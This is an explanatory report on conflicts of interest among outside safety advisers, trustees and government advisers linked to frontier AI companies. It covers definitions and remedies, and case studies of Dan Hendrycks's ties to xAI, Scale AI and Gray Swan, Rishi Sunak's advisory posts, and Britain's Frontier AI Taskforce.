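# Conflicts of interest among outside safety advisers to frontier AI companies

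## What outside safety advisers do, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Besides their own safety staff, they consult outsiders: academics, heads of non-profit organisations, former officials, and groups that specialise in testing models. These advisers give opinions on how dangerous a model is, whether the company's precautions are good enough and what the law should require. Legislators, customers and the public rely heavily on these opinions because they can rarely inspect a model or a company's internal records themselves.

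Many outside safety advisers have ties to the companies they judge. A developer may pay them, let them study its models before release, or fund the organisation that employs them. Some work with several developers at once, and others advise one developer while arguing publicly for or against rules that would bind the whole industry. Such ties can create a conflict of interest, in which money, loyalty or access could distort a judgement that others rely on. Most of the vocabulary for these conflicts comes from medicine, auditing and public administration, where the problem arose long before the AI industry existed.

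### The outside roles

An individual adviser has the loosest arrangement. A founder or executive invites her under a private contract and can usually dismiss her just as easily. She may be unpaid or receive a fee or shares. The company decides what she sees, normally after she signs a confidentiality agreement, and she cannot block any of its decisions. If the company ignores her, she can resign, but she can explain why only as far as the agreement allows. Dan Hendrycks held posts of this kind at xAI and Scale AI while backing a California AI bill. An advisory council is a group of such advisers who meet on a schedule. The company picks the members, may pay them a fee, briefs them in confidence and can dissolve the council. Executives may find it harder to ignore a council's joint opinion than one person's, but they are still free to ignore it.

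Directors can block company decisions. The board of a venture-backed start-up answers to the stockholders, hires and fires senior managers, and approves the budget, according to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). Directors therefore see a lot of company information and must keep most of it confidential. Companies often pay them in shares, which helps align them with stockholders, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

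A board can have less power in practice than it has in law. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman had his job back within five days, and only one director from the time of his dismissal, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

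A trustee of a governance body has a less direct role and chooses directors. The main example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones for one-year terms, after consulting the company. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, it stated that trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service. His appointment brought the number of trustees to four.

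*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside counsel on the Trust's design, describes the agreement that governs what information trustees can see. Trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for instance, to protect customers' confidential information or when the effort would plainly outweigh the benefit. Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions by the board, but this does not give them a veto. Their power lies in appointing directors. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic reported that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority.

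Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing keeps that arrangement. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the Trust can elect and remove most of the board but does not manage daily operations. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trustees have no financial stake, but people with a very large one can change the trustees' powers. Morley and colleagues describe a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

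A contracted evaluator is usually an organisation that the developer hires to test a model or review a safety practice. The developer pays a fee or supplies free access, and can decline to hire it again. The contract sets what the evaluator can see and what it must keep secret. The evaluator can report that a model failed a test, but the developer decides whether to release the model. An embedded evaluator does similar work from inside the developer, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators. They see far more than contracted evaluators and have far more to keep secret, so the contract terms on what they can publish matter a great deal.

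A government adviser's duty is to the public. A minister or agency makes the appointment and can end it, and any pay comes from the state. The adviser may see secrets from several competing companies. The *Conflicts of interest policy* of the Competition and Markets Authority, a British regulator, extends the duty of confidentiality beyond the end of the post. Most government advisers only make recommendations, but some outsiders on public panels do more. For example, those who assess grant applications for Britain's Medical Research Council score and rank them, according to UK Research and Innovation's *Conflicts of interest* guidance.

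### Conflict as a feature of the situation

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), he described conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as the welfare of patients or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional may want, typically money. Under Thompson's later definition, in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), a conflict exists when past experience of similar cases gives people good reason to believe that the circumstances create a substantial risk of undue influence.

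A safety adviser's primary interest is an accurate judgement of the dangers and of the precautions against them. An evaluator who owns shares in the company therefore has a conflict of interest. A director also has obligations to stockholders, so owning shares helps with that part of her job by aligning her financial interests with theirs, but it may interfere with her judgement about safety.

On this definition, a conflict is a property of the situation, so pointing one out accuses nobody. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) likewise provides that a conflict, or the appearance of one, does not imply wrongdoing. If the secondary interest does influence an adviser's work improperly, the offence is called something else, such as misconduct or bribery. An adviser who says money would never sway her may be telling the truth, but Thompson would reply that this is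 beside the point. Outsiders cannot read her motives, an inquiry into them would be intrusive, and she may not fully know them herself. Judging the advice on its merits does not solve the problem, because the people who depend on expert advice are often the least able to check it, and those who can check it may do so only after the damage is done.

Many organisations sort conflicts into actual, potential and perceived, but they don't always define these terms the same way. *Policies on doctors’ declaration of interests in medical organisations* found the three categories in 29 of 31 policies. In its guidelines for public officials, the OECD (2003) counts a conflict as actual if private interests could improperly influence official duties. The CMA uses the term only when an outside interest already impairs or influences someone's judgement, which is close to what the OECD would call misconduct.

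The OECD's usage fits Thompson's definition better. Under that usage, an adviser has an actual conflict if she owns shares in her client, even if she never thinks about them. She has a potential conflict if she may later join a government panel that judges the client. She has a perceived conflict if she sold her shares last year but told nobody, because a reasonable outsider would still doubt her.

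Thompson would drop the category of perceived conflicts. All conflicts involve appearances, he argues, because the people who worry about them cannot see motives. A separate label suggests that appearances matter less, and it invites accusations from anyone with a suspicion. Such accusations are less likely if the term covers only doubts that a reasonable person who knows the public facts would have, and with that limit the term is worth keeping.

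Auditors similarly distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. In the auditing standards set out in *Independence*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls the first "independence of mind" and defines it as freedom from influences that compromise professional judgement. It defines the second as the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed third party to doubt that freedom. The SEC's *Final Rule* on the auditors of American companies gives the reason for testing both: other people can generally assess a state of mind only from external facts. An auditor therefore fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. As the SEC (2022) later repeated, those facts include every relationship between auditor and client, not only those connected with the audit.

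Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter on medicine that builds on Thompson's work, sets out two criteria for assessing them, which are how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects and whether anyone independent reviews it. A seat on a company's scientific advisory board therefore counts as more serious than a fee for a single talk. Discretion is a particular concern in safety advice because, where no standard method exists for deciding that a model is safe enough, advisers have to rely on their own judgement.

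### What an adviser may want besides a salary

Equity is the most obvious of the other interests, because a single favourable finding can sharply raise its value. Future work is another, and the OECD notes that officials who negotiate their next job while still in office are widely thought to have a conflict. Under the CMA's policy, a conflict can also arise when a close friend works for or advises a company under investigation, and an unpaid advisory post can matter as much as a paid one. Organisations can become dependent on a client, and GAO lists undue reliance on income from one client among the threats to an auditor's independence. GAO also lists self-review, and an adviser who helped write a developer's safety policy is poorly placed to grade it later.

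Rules still concentrate on money. Thompson argues that this is because regulators can count it, not because it is more corrupting than ambition or loyalty. The National Academies add that drug and device companies exert influence mainly through money because they cannot hand out professional rewards such as scientific prizes. That argument applies poorly to AI, because frontier developers control the models that safety researchers study. Early access to an unreleased model can let a researcher write papers that nobody else could, and gain professional standing from them, without any payment.

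Loyalty to a cause is harder to classify as a conflict of interest. GAO treats political, ideological or social convictions as a threat to objectivity if they are strong enough. But a safety adviser's conviction that AI is dangerous may be the reason she took up the work, and it overlaps with the primary interest. The CMA has a workable test for this, under which a decision-maker may hold an initial view as long as she can still decide the case without being led by it.

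### The standard remedies

Disclosure means telling the people who rely on a judgement about ties that could influence it. This ends the secrecy but doesn't remove the interest. Thompson thinks disclosure is often necessary but usually insufficient, because the audience may not know how to interpret the information or may have no other expert to turn to. He thinks people should disclose whatever the audience needs to assess how severe the conflict is, which is much more than a list of employers.

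Recusal means standing aside from a particular decision. Under UKRI's guidance, a panellist may have to leave the room for the whole discussion, take no part in the scoring and not see the reviewers' comments. The CMA presumes that any board member with a financial interest above £10,000 in a matter will be recused from it. Recusal takes the person out of the decision, but her colleagues still know what she thinks. It works poorly for someone whose client has a stake in nearly every question she is competent to answer.

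Divestment, the sale of a holding, ends the financial interest but doesn't address friendships or hopes of future work. A cooling-off period addresses some of those hopes by making people wait before they move between a company and a body that judges it. For two years after they leave, CMA board members need approval before taking certain jobs, and the approval may come with a waiting period, though they still keep what they learned in the post.

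Exclusion, which Thompson calls prohibition, bars a person from a role. His example is a rule that keeps a drug manufacturer's employees off the committee that writes guidelines for the drug's use. This is the most thorough remedy, but it also loses the most expertise. Sometimes that loss is too great, as when the inventor of a treatment is the only person who can design a valid trial of it. Exclusion can be partial, though. A researcher with a patent on a drug might advise on the dose without leading the trial.

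### An invented example

Suppose a researcher advises a frontier developer called Alder. She owns no shares, is paid ten dollars a year and has signed a confidentiality agreement. A bill before a state legislature would make every developer test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. Alder already runs most of the tests and would spend $2 million a year to comply. Its two main rivals would have to build testing teams and would spend $20 million each. She testifies for the bill, which she has favoured for years.

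She gains no money, but she pleases a client whose rivals would bear most of the cost, and she keeps her early access to Alder's models. The hearing also adds to her standing and helps a cause she believes in. Opposing the bill would have been riskier, since Alder could have ended both the arrangement and her access. The committee cannot tell which of these considerations influenced her, if any.

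That doubt makes her support less persuasive even if she is honest. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that the bill is good, and believes that an expert without ties would support a good bill 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. Support from such an expert raises the legislator's confidence to about 73%. Now suppose the legislator also thinks there is a 50% chance that this adviser would support anything that helped Alder. The legislator would then expect the adviser to support a good bill 90% of the time and a bad one 65% of the time, so her support raises confidence only to about 58%. Had she opposed the bill, her testimony would have counted as much as that of an expert without ties, because an adviser biased toward Alder would not have opposed a bill that helped it.

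A separate difficulty is that her duties can conflict. If she has seen an internal report in which Alder's model passed every test the bill would require and then did something dangerous, she has a duty to answer the committee fully and a duty to keep Alder's secrets. The National Academies would call this a conflict of obligation, in which both duties are legitimate. She has also seen Alder's methods but not its rivals', so she may take Alder's for the natural standard.

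Disclosure would let the committee discount her testimony appropriately, provided that she mentions her access, the confidentiality agreement and how the costs are distributed. Saying only "I hold no equity" would be true but misleading. Divestment would not help, because she has nothing to sell. She could recuse herself from the hearing, but the committee would lose her expertise. She could instead recuse herself from any work for Alder on the bill, which would at least keep her out of its lobbying. A cooling-off period would reduce the influence of future access on her, but the vote would probably come first. The committee could also hear her as an adviser to Alder rather than as an independent witness, and it would lose very little by doing so.

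None of this gets the internal report to the legislators. They would see it only if Alder released her from the confidentiality agreement, or if the committee somehow learned that the report exists and had the power to demand it.

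## Dan Hendrycks, adviser to xAI and Scale AI and backer of a California AI bill

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that researches the dangers of AI and campaigns for laws against them. In 2023 he also became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's newly founded frontier developer. The following year he took a similar post at Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models. Meanwhile, the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, and Hendrycks held a stake in Gray Swan AI, a start-up that critics expected to profit from the bill. He took only token pay from xAI and Scale AI, and he gave up the Gray Swan stake after critics objected. His case therefore shows fairly clearly which conflicts of interest remain when an adviser has almost no money at stake.

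### A dollar a year from xAI

The center was already prominent when xAI launched. In May 2023 it published a statement, signed by more than 500 academics and industry leaders, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Around the same time, its newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, warned that a new AI company under Musk would probably increase competition and leave developers less time for safety. According to TIME, Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, which led to xAI recruiting him.

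Hendrycks told TIME that the newsletter's warning still stood. He had brought up competitive pressure at his first meeting with Musk, who agreed that they should not try to win "the extinction race". Hendrycks expected xAI to become a leading developer with or without his help, because Musk had so much money, and he preferred to advise it on making its systems as safe as possible. xAI paid him $1 a year and he held no equity. He said he had chosen this arrangement to avoid conflicts of interest.

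Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) quoted a statement in which he joked that the post paid twelve times as much as xAI, "namely $12 a year instead of $1". He again had no equity. He had already worked with the company for about a year on research and model evaluations, so the title formalized an existing relationship. Goldman also noted that Scale AI could gain his connections across the industry and perhaps, through Musk, a better link to the incoming Trump administration.

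Hendrycks still held both posts in October 2025, when Observer (2025) described his work. Much of it was assessing risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks and keeping AI systems below set danger thresholds, which he wanted to make stricter over time. He also measured political bias in chatbots. Musk also had a commercial interest in that subject, because he promoted xAI's chatbot, Grok, as less "woke" than its competitors.

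Hendrycks could have resigned from both companies and lost only $13 a year in pay, so neither could use his income to keep him quiet. He also had no equity, so he had nothing to gain financially from saying something that raised a company's value. Under rules based on amounts of money, such as the CMA's threshold for recusal, he would have very little conflict of interest.

But the CMA's policy also treats unpaid advisory posts as possible conflicts, and Hendrycks's case shows why. He joined xAI to influence its safety work, and he could do that only while the company wanted him there, however low his salary. If he had criticised xAI harshly in public, he might have lost that influence.

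A token salary can also make a post look more independent than it is. The biography of Hendrycks published by SCAI (2025), a Singaporean conference on AI, said he held his xAI role "independently with a symbolic $1 salary and no equity". That is a fair account of his finances, but the biography introduced him to delegates as "AI Safety Advisor, xAI" and mentioned the Center for AI Safety only in the text underneath.

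### SB 1047 and the Gray Swan dispute

State senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, but outside organisations helped write it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources among its backers, credits much of the detail to three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that contributed a plan for a public computing cluster.

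The center worked through a separate lobbying arm. Its senior policy counsel said the center had set up the arm "partially" because Wiener had contacted them and they wanted an organization for more direct policy work (Gorrell, 2024, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*). In early June 2024, *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024) named Hendrycks as one of the bill's chief backers, mentioned his post at xAI, and specified that he was speaking for the center.

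Two parts of the bill would have created work for people who test AI models. According to Quach's description in June, developers would have had to state under oath that their models could not carry out nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber attacks that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Doing so honestly would have required a great deal of testing, and many developers would have bought some of it from outside. The bill also required audits, which would have created demand for people and tools to check whether developers had complied.

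Gray Swan launched publicly on 18 June 2024, about a month after the state Senate passed the bill. The next day Gorrell reported that Hendrycks had co-founded it, and described it as a compliance company whose tools seemed well suited to supplying the kind of auditing data the bill would require. The lobbying arm of Hendrycks's center had helped draft the bill, so he stood to profit from a market his own organisation was trying to create. Gorrell wrote cautiously that one of the bill's co-sponsors "could have a significant conflict of interest".

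On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) replied that it took no position on SB 1047. It said it was not an auditing company, would never become one, and would not design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. It said it aimed to sell developers of every size tools that made AI systems more secure and reliable. The company also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire financial stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

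The denial is plausible, because the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models and most of Gray Swan's intended customers would have fallen outside it. But the company could have benefited without selling audits. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that the bill would have required developers to protect their models from malicious hackers and made them liable if they lost control of their software. Gray Swan sold AI security, and both provisions would probably have increased spending on it.

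Gray Swan said the divestment was meant "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". By the OECD's definition, however, a stake in a company that might profit from the bill was an actual conflict, whether or not it influenced Hendrycks. He had been warning about AI for years and would very likely have backed such a bill even if Gray Swan had never existed.

Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan in July, so he had no financial interest in the final votes or the governor's decision. But the company had operated privately before its launch, so he probably held the stake while the center was helping to write the bill. Divestment could not remove doubt about the text already written. Only a review of the audit provisions by someone without a stake could have done that. However, the bill's wealthy and determined opponents had good reason to look for a clause that favoured his company.

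### Co-founder, investor or adviser

Reports differ on Hendrycks's connection to Gray Swan. Gorrell called him a co-founder, Goldman called him an investor, and the company called him an adviser. All three could be true, since he could have helped found the company, owned a stake in it and advised it.

Gray Swan did not dispute that Hendrycks was a co-founder. The title of its statement announcing his divestment referred to "Our Founding Team", and the company confirmed that he had a financial stake. Most likely, he helped to found the company and advised it while holding equity until late July 2024, then continued as an unpaid adviser without equity. "Investor" fits least well, because founders often receive shares without putting in money and the company's statement does not mention any investment by him.

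Hendrycks remained an adviser to Gray Swan after he no longer held a stake in it, so he kept an interest in the company's success and a loyalty to its founders. That is a much weaker interest than equity, but the role still connected him to a business that sells to developers. Gray Swan is also linked to an OpenAI director.

The stake Hendrycks gave up was in Gray Swan and was worth nowhere near $20 million. Astral Codex Ten wrote that he had a reputation for being incorruptible because he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" used it to discredit his lobbying. The blog added a footnote after some readers objected. The $20 million figure came from Hendrycks, who says he turned down that much equity from xAI.

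The original sentence therefore combined two separate decisions. He divested from Gray Swan in response to critics, and nobody has published what that cost him. He also declined a much larger sum from xAI, but the evidence for the amount is his own word, and the footnote does not date the offer. If he declined it when he joined in 2023, that was a year before the row over the bill. Turning down that much money would be stronger evidence of character than divesting under pressure, because no journalist was asking him to do it. The offer would also show how much xAI thought his involvement was worth.

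### Musk's endorsement and Newsom's veto

Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, in the last week of the legislative term. He wrote that the decision was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill because of the risk AI posed to the public. He added that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years.

This put Hendrycks in roughly the position of the invented adviser at Alder, who testified for a bill that her client also favoured. The timing counts in his favour, though, because he was publicly backing the bill by early June, almost three months before Musk endorsed it, and so was not following a position his client had already announced. He may even have influenced Musk. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for the endorsement, but Musk may have needed little persuading, since Quach reports that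 Musk had already given millions to the Future of Life Institute, another group that supported the bill.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have helped xAI against its competitors. Hetzner noted that it would probably have affected Musk too, because xAI had just opened a large supercomputer in Memphis. A young company might have found the rules harder to meet than Google would have. But a company trying to catch up could have gained from any law that slowed the leaders. Someone who suspected Hendrycks of serving xAI's interests would first have to show which effect was larger.

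The legislature passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the part of his letter that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention Hendrycks's ties in that passage. The blog blames the veto mainly on wealthy technology investors close to Newsom.

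Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who attacked the bill, also had a stake in the industry. She had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Members of Congress cited her article against the bill, but according to a complaint reproduced in Astral Codex Ten, neither the article nor their statements mentioned these ties.

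### Praise for Musk

A year after the veto, at a technology conference on 27 October 2025, Hendrycks said Musk took AI safety "much more seriously" than other company leaders did. He cited SB 1047, which he said no other AI company had officially supported. He also called Musk "a very enjoyable person to work with". When asked about the antisemitic remarks Grok had produced earlier that year, he said xAI had since added checks and delays before releasing updates, which he called "a very positive development".

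Some of this is right, since Musk did endorse a bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, and an adviser who works with him regularly knows more about his views than most outsiders do. But Hendrycks had several reasons to think well of Musk, none of them financial. He enjoyed the work, his influence at xAI depended on Musk's goodwill, and the bill Musk endorsed was one Hendrycks had helped write. Hendrycks also advised xAI on its safety thresholds, so when he judged the company's precautions he was partly judging his own work, which GAO would call a self-review threat.

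His comparison with other companies also gave Anthropic too little credit. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic hesitated over an early version of SB 1047 but supported it after the bill's authors took account of its feedback. Hendrycks may have been relying on the word "officially", but a listener who knew nothing else about the bill would have concluded that Musk's company was the only AI company to support it.

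Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, later gave a much less favourable account of the company. He claims in a lawsuit that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. That was about a month before Hendrycks praised Musk on stage. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, the suit alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored his directions. These are one side's claims, and xAI did not immediately respond to them. If they are accurate, Hendrycks could have been right about Musk's intentions but given a misleading impression of what the company did.

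The center appointed Kim, an engineer whom xAI had dismissed, as its president in June 2026, a week before he filed the suit. The appointment is evidence against the idea that Hendrycks's tie to xAI had made the center protective of the company, because an organisation that wanted above all to please Musk would have been unlikely to hire Kim.

### Speaking for the center

Token pay and divestment did not change Hendrycks's position as head of the center. So many prominent people had signed its 2023 statement that journalists and legislators could easily mistake the center's views for those of AI safety researchers in general. His work advising xAI therefore affected how people saw the whole organisation, and some critics argue that the center lost its neutrality as a result.

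The campaign for SB 1047 separated some roles. The lobbying arm was a distinct body, and Hendrycks spoke to Quach as the center's director, not as xAI's adviser. Such labels identify the organisation responsible for a statement, but they can't separate the speaker's own interests, and Hendrycks had the same reasons to keep Musk's goodwill in either role. A stricter remedy would have been recusal, with a colleague speaking for the center on any bill that affected xAI. The campaign would then have lost its best-known advocate, and since almost every serious AI bill affects xAI, he would have had to stay out of most of the center's policy work.

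The center depended far more on philanthropists' money than its director did on xAI's. Gorrell puts its grants from Open Philanthropy at around $10 million, and Quach reports millions in donations from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Those donors wanted the center to reduce the risks of AI, which is also its stated purpose, but relying on a few donors could still have discouraged it from taking positions they disliked.

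### New owners and a departure in 2026

By June 2026 xAI was a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which was days away from a planned stock market listing. Hendrycks's advisory role now connected him to a much larger business. The planned listing also weakened his 2025 argument that Musk could take public stands on safety because he did not have to worry about "sucking up to" investors. A listed company has many more investors to satisfy. An adviser's praise may also encourage them to buy shares, which makes it more valuable to the company even if the adviser earns nothing from it.

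In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Hendrycks argued that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total well-being, might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs. The essay's keywords include xAI's competitors Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but not xAI. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since utilitarian ideas may be less common at xAI.

Hendrycks appears to have left his company posts on 18 November 2026. At the DealBook Summit in New York that day, the moderator, Michael Barbaro, said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Constantin does not name the companies, but by Barbaro's description Hendrycks no longer advised xAI or Scale AI.

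On the panel, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exemptions for narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold. Developers could keep selling access to their existing models. He said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. The pause would stop xAI's largest runs along with everyone else's, so suspicion that he is still loyal to Musk is no reason to discount the proposal.

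His criticism of Anthropic is different, because it could help his former client. He told the panel that Anthropic had no safety plan. On the same day, one day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center put its name to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges while racing to build AI that improves itself. It does not name Anthropic's "rivals" in the same race, on the grounds that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder whom Hendrycks had emailed in 2023, also signed the statement.

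The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the center joined a coalition of signatories, but Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the center published the statement itself. Collecting signatures from Nobel laureates takes more than a few hours, so if Mint is right, the center was probably preparing a campaign against one of xAI's main competitors while its director still advised xAI.

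Leaving the posts first was better than keeping them, but a gap of a few hours does little of what a cooling-off period is meant to do. The charge against Anthropic does not depend on Hendrycks, since the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl also signed it. His future statements about xAI will be a better test of how much his post there affected him, as far as any confidentiality terms allow him to speak.

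## Trustees, directors and government advisers with ties to several AI companies

Hendrycks largely decided for himself how to handle his conflicts of interest. He chose to take a dollar a year from xAI, and he gave up his stake in Gray Swan when critics objected to it. Other outsiders have to follow rules attached to their posts. A former British minister has to seek official advice before taking a job, members of a government taskforce come under their department's conflicts policy, and Anthropic's trustees can have no financial stake in the company. These rules removed or reduced some conflicts, but each deals with a particular interest, such as shares or lobbying, and the people it covered usually had others.

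### Rishi Sunak at Microsoft and Anthropic

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister until July 2024, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, while still a member of Parliament. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers on outside jobs to protect the integrity of government, addressed the two posts in separate letters.

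Microsoft and Anthropic had competing interests. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft post, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, had invested more than $13 billion in it since 2019, and had built ChatGPT into its own products. Anthropic's model, Claude, competes with ChatGPT.

ACOBA focused mainly on Sunak's time in government. He had been the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and launched the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests new models. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post, people could see such policies as benefiting a company like Anthropic. But apart from large events, he had met the company only once, at a round table in May 2023 attended by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic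 specifically. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

His links to Microsoft were closer. As prime minister he had announced a £2.5 billion investment by the company in Britain, and he had met OpenAI one-to-one. Microsoft is also a large government supplier, and ACOBA's letter gives two figures for the value of that business, £1.4 billion and £1.8 billion a year. But during his premiership Parliament passed a competition law that could hurt Microsoft's cloud business, which is some evidence that he had not been courting a future employer. ACOBA again found no sign that he had.

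The two sets of conditions were nearly identical. Sunak could not use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the government for either company, initiate contact with it on their behalf or advise them on bids for its contracts. He also had to confine his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that conflicted with his time as prime minister. Sunak had already said he would not lobby the government or have any contact with it. ACOBA still made the ban on initiating contact a formal condition, because it thought any approach from a former prime minister would look like lobbying, whatever he intended.

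The Cabinet Office had recommended another condition, that he should not advise clients or investors with whom he'd had material dealings as prime minister, but ACOBA left it out of both letters. The condition might have mattered at Microsoft, because OpenAI was a client that ran its operations on Microsoft's cloud, and he had met OpenAI's leaders while in office.

The two years began on his last day in office, in July 2024 according to ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi*, so most of the conditions expired in July 2026, about nine months after he took the posts. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and a separate parliamentary rule forbids paid lobbying for as long as he is an MP. ACOBA also told him to report any change in his role, but it closed three days after the date on his letters, on 12 October 2025 according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*, a notice about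 another appointment.

Sunak told ACOBA he would give his pay from both companies to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up. Like Hendrycks's token salary, donating the pay reduces his personal gain without ending the relationship, and the charity receives more if he keeps the posts.

None of the conditions deals with the rivalry between Sunak's two clients. He could learn about Microsoft's strategy in one meeting and advise Anthropic in the next, and only the companies' own confidentiality terms would stop him from using what he had heard. ACOBA had no reason to protect Microsoft from Anthropic, and both companies could protect themselves because the appointments were public. The public has less protection, because if Sunak argues in Parliament for a particular approach to AI regulation, listeners have to consider the interests of both clients, which may differ.

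### Company ties on Britain's AI taskforce

Sunak moved from government to AI companies. Two years earlier, his government had brought people with company ties into the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models for safety research. Shortly before the 2023 summit, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published a report that called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times published a shorter version as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

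Paul Christiano, one of the taskforce's two expert researchers, had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as people intend. He left in 2021 and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that became one of the government's technical partners for the summit. The Citizens wrote that it was unclear whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Byline Times asked the department, which did not answer.

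The critics also pointed to a $30 million grant that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. At the time, Christiano was an OpenAI employee and a technical adviser to the foundation, and he lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens appears to have learned this from Open Philanthropy, since it links to the relationship disclosures on the foundation's page about the grant.

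Neither article mentioned that Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This was a stronger objection than a job he had left two years earlier. As a trustee, he had a continuing duty to help Anthropic balance profit with its mission, and he would help choose some of its directors. The government taskforce he worked for would study Anthropic's models and its competitors' models. He could not own Anthropic shares as a trustee, and both posts involved reducing the dangers of AI, so his duties would often have been compatible. They would have conflicted if the taskforce had found a serious fault in an Anthropic model, or had to judge whether Anthropic or OpenAI was taking more care.

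Matt Clifford was vice-chair of the taskforce's expert advisory board and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in technology start-ups, and took a sabbatical from it to work for the government. DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in the firm in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. The Citizens described Clifford as "deep in Google money", which is an overstatement because the investors it names were two individuals, not Google. But Hassabis still led one of the companies whose models the taskforce would examine, and Clifford had reason to be grateful to him. A sabbatical does not end an ownership stake, and Clifford could expect to need investors again when he returned.

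The Citizens described an institutional tie between Google, which owns DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also served on the taskforce. Bengio was the founder and scientific director of Mila, a research institute in Quebec that received $10 million from Google in three grants between 2016 and 2022. Byline Times acknowledged that such grants might partly reflect a decline in public funding for research. Bengio could have an interest in the grants without receiving any of the money himself, because a director who loses a large donor has to find another or cut the institute's work.

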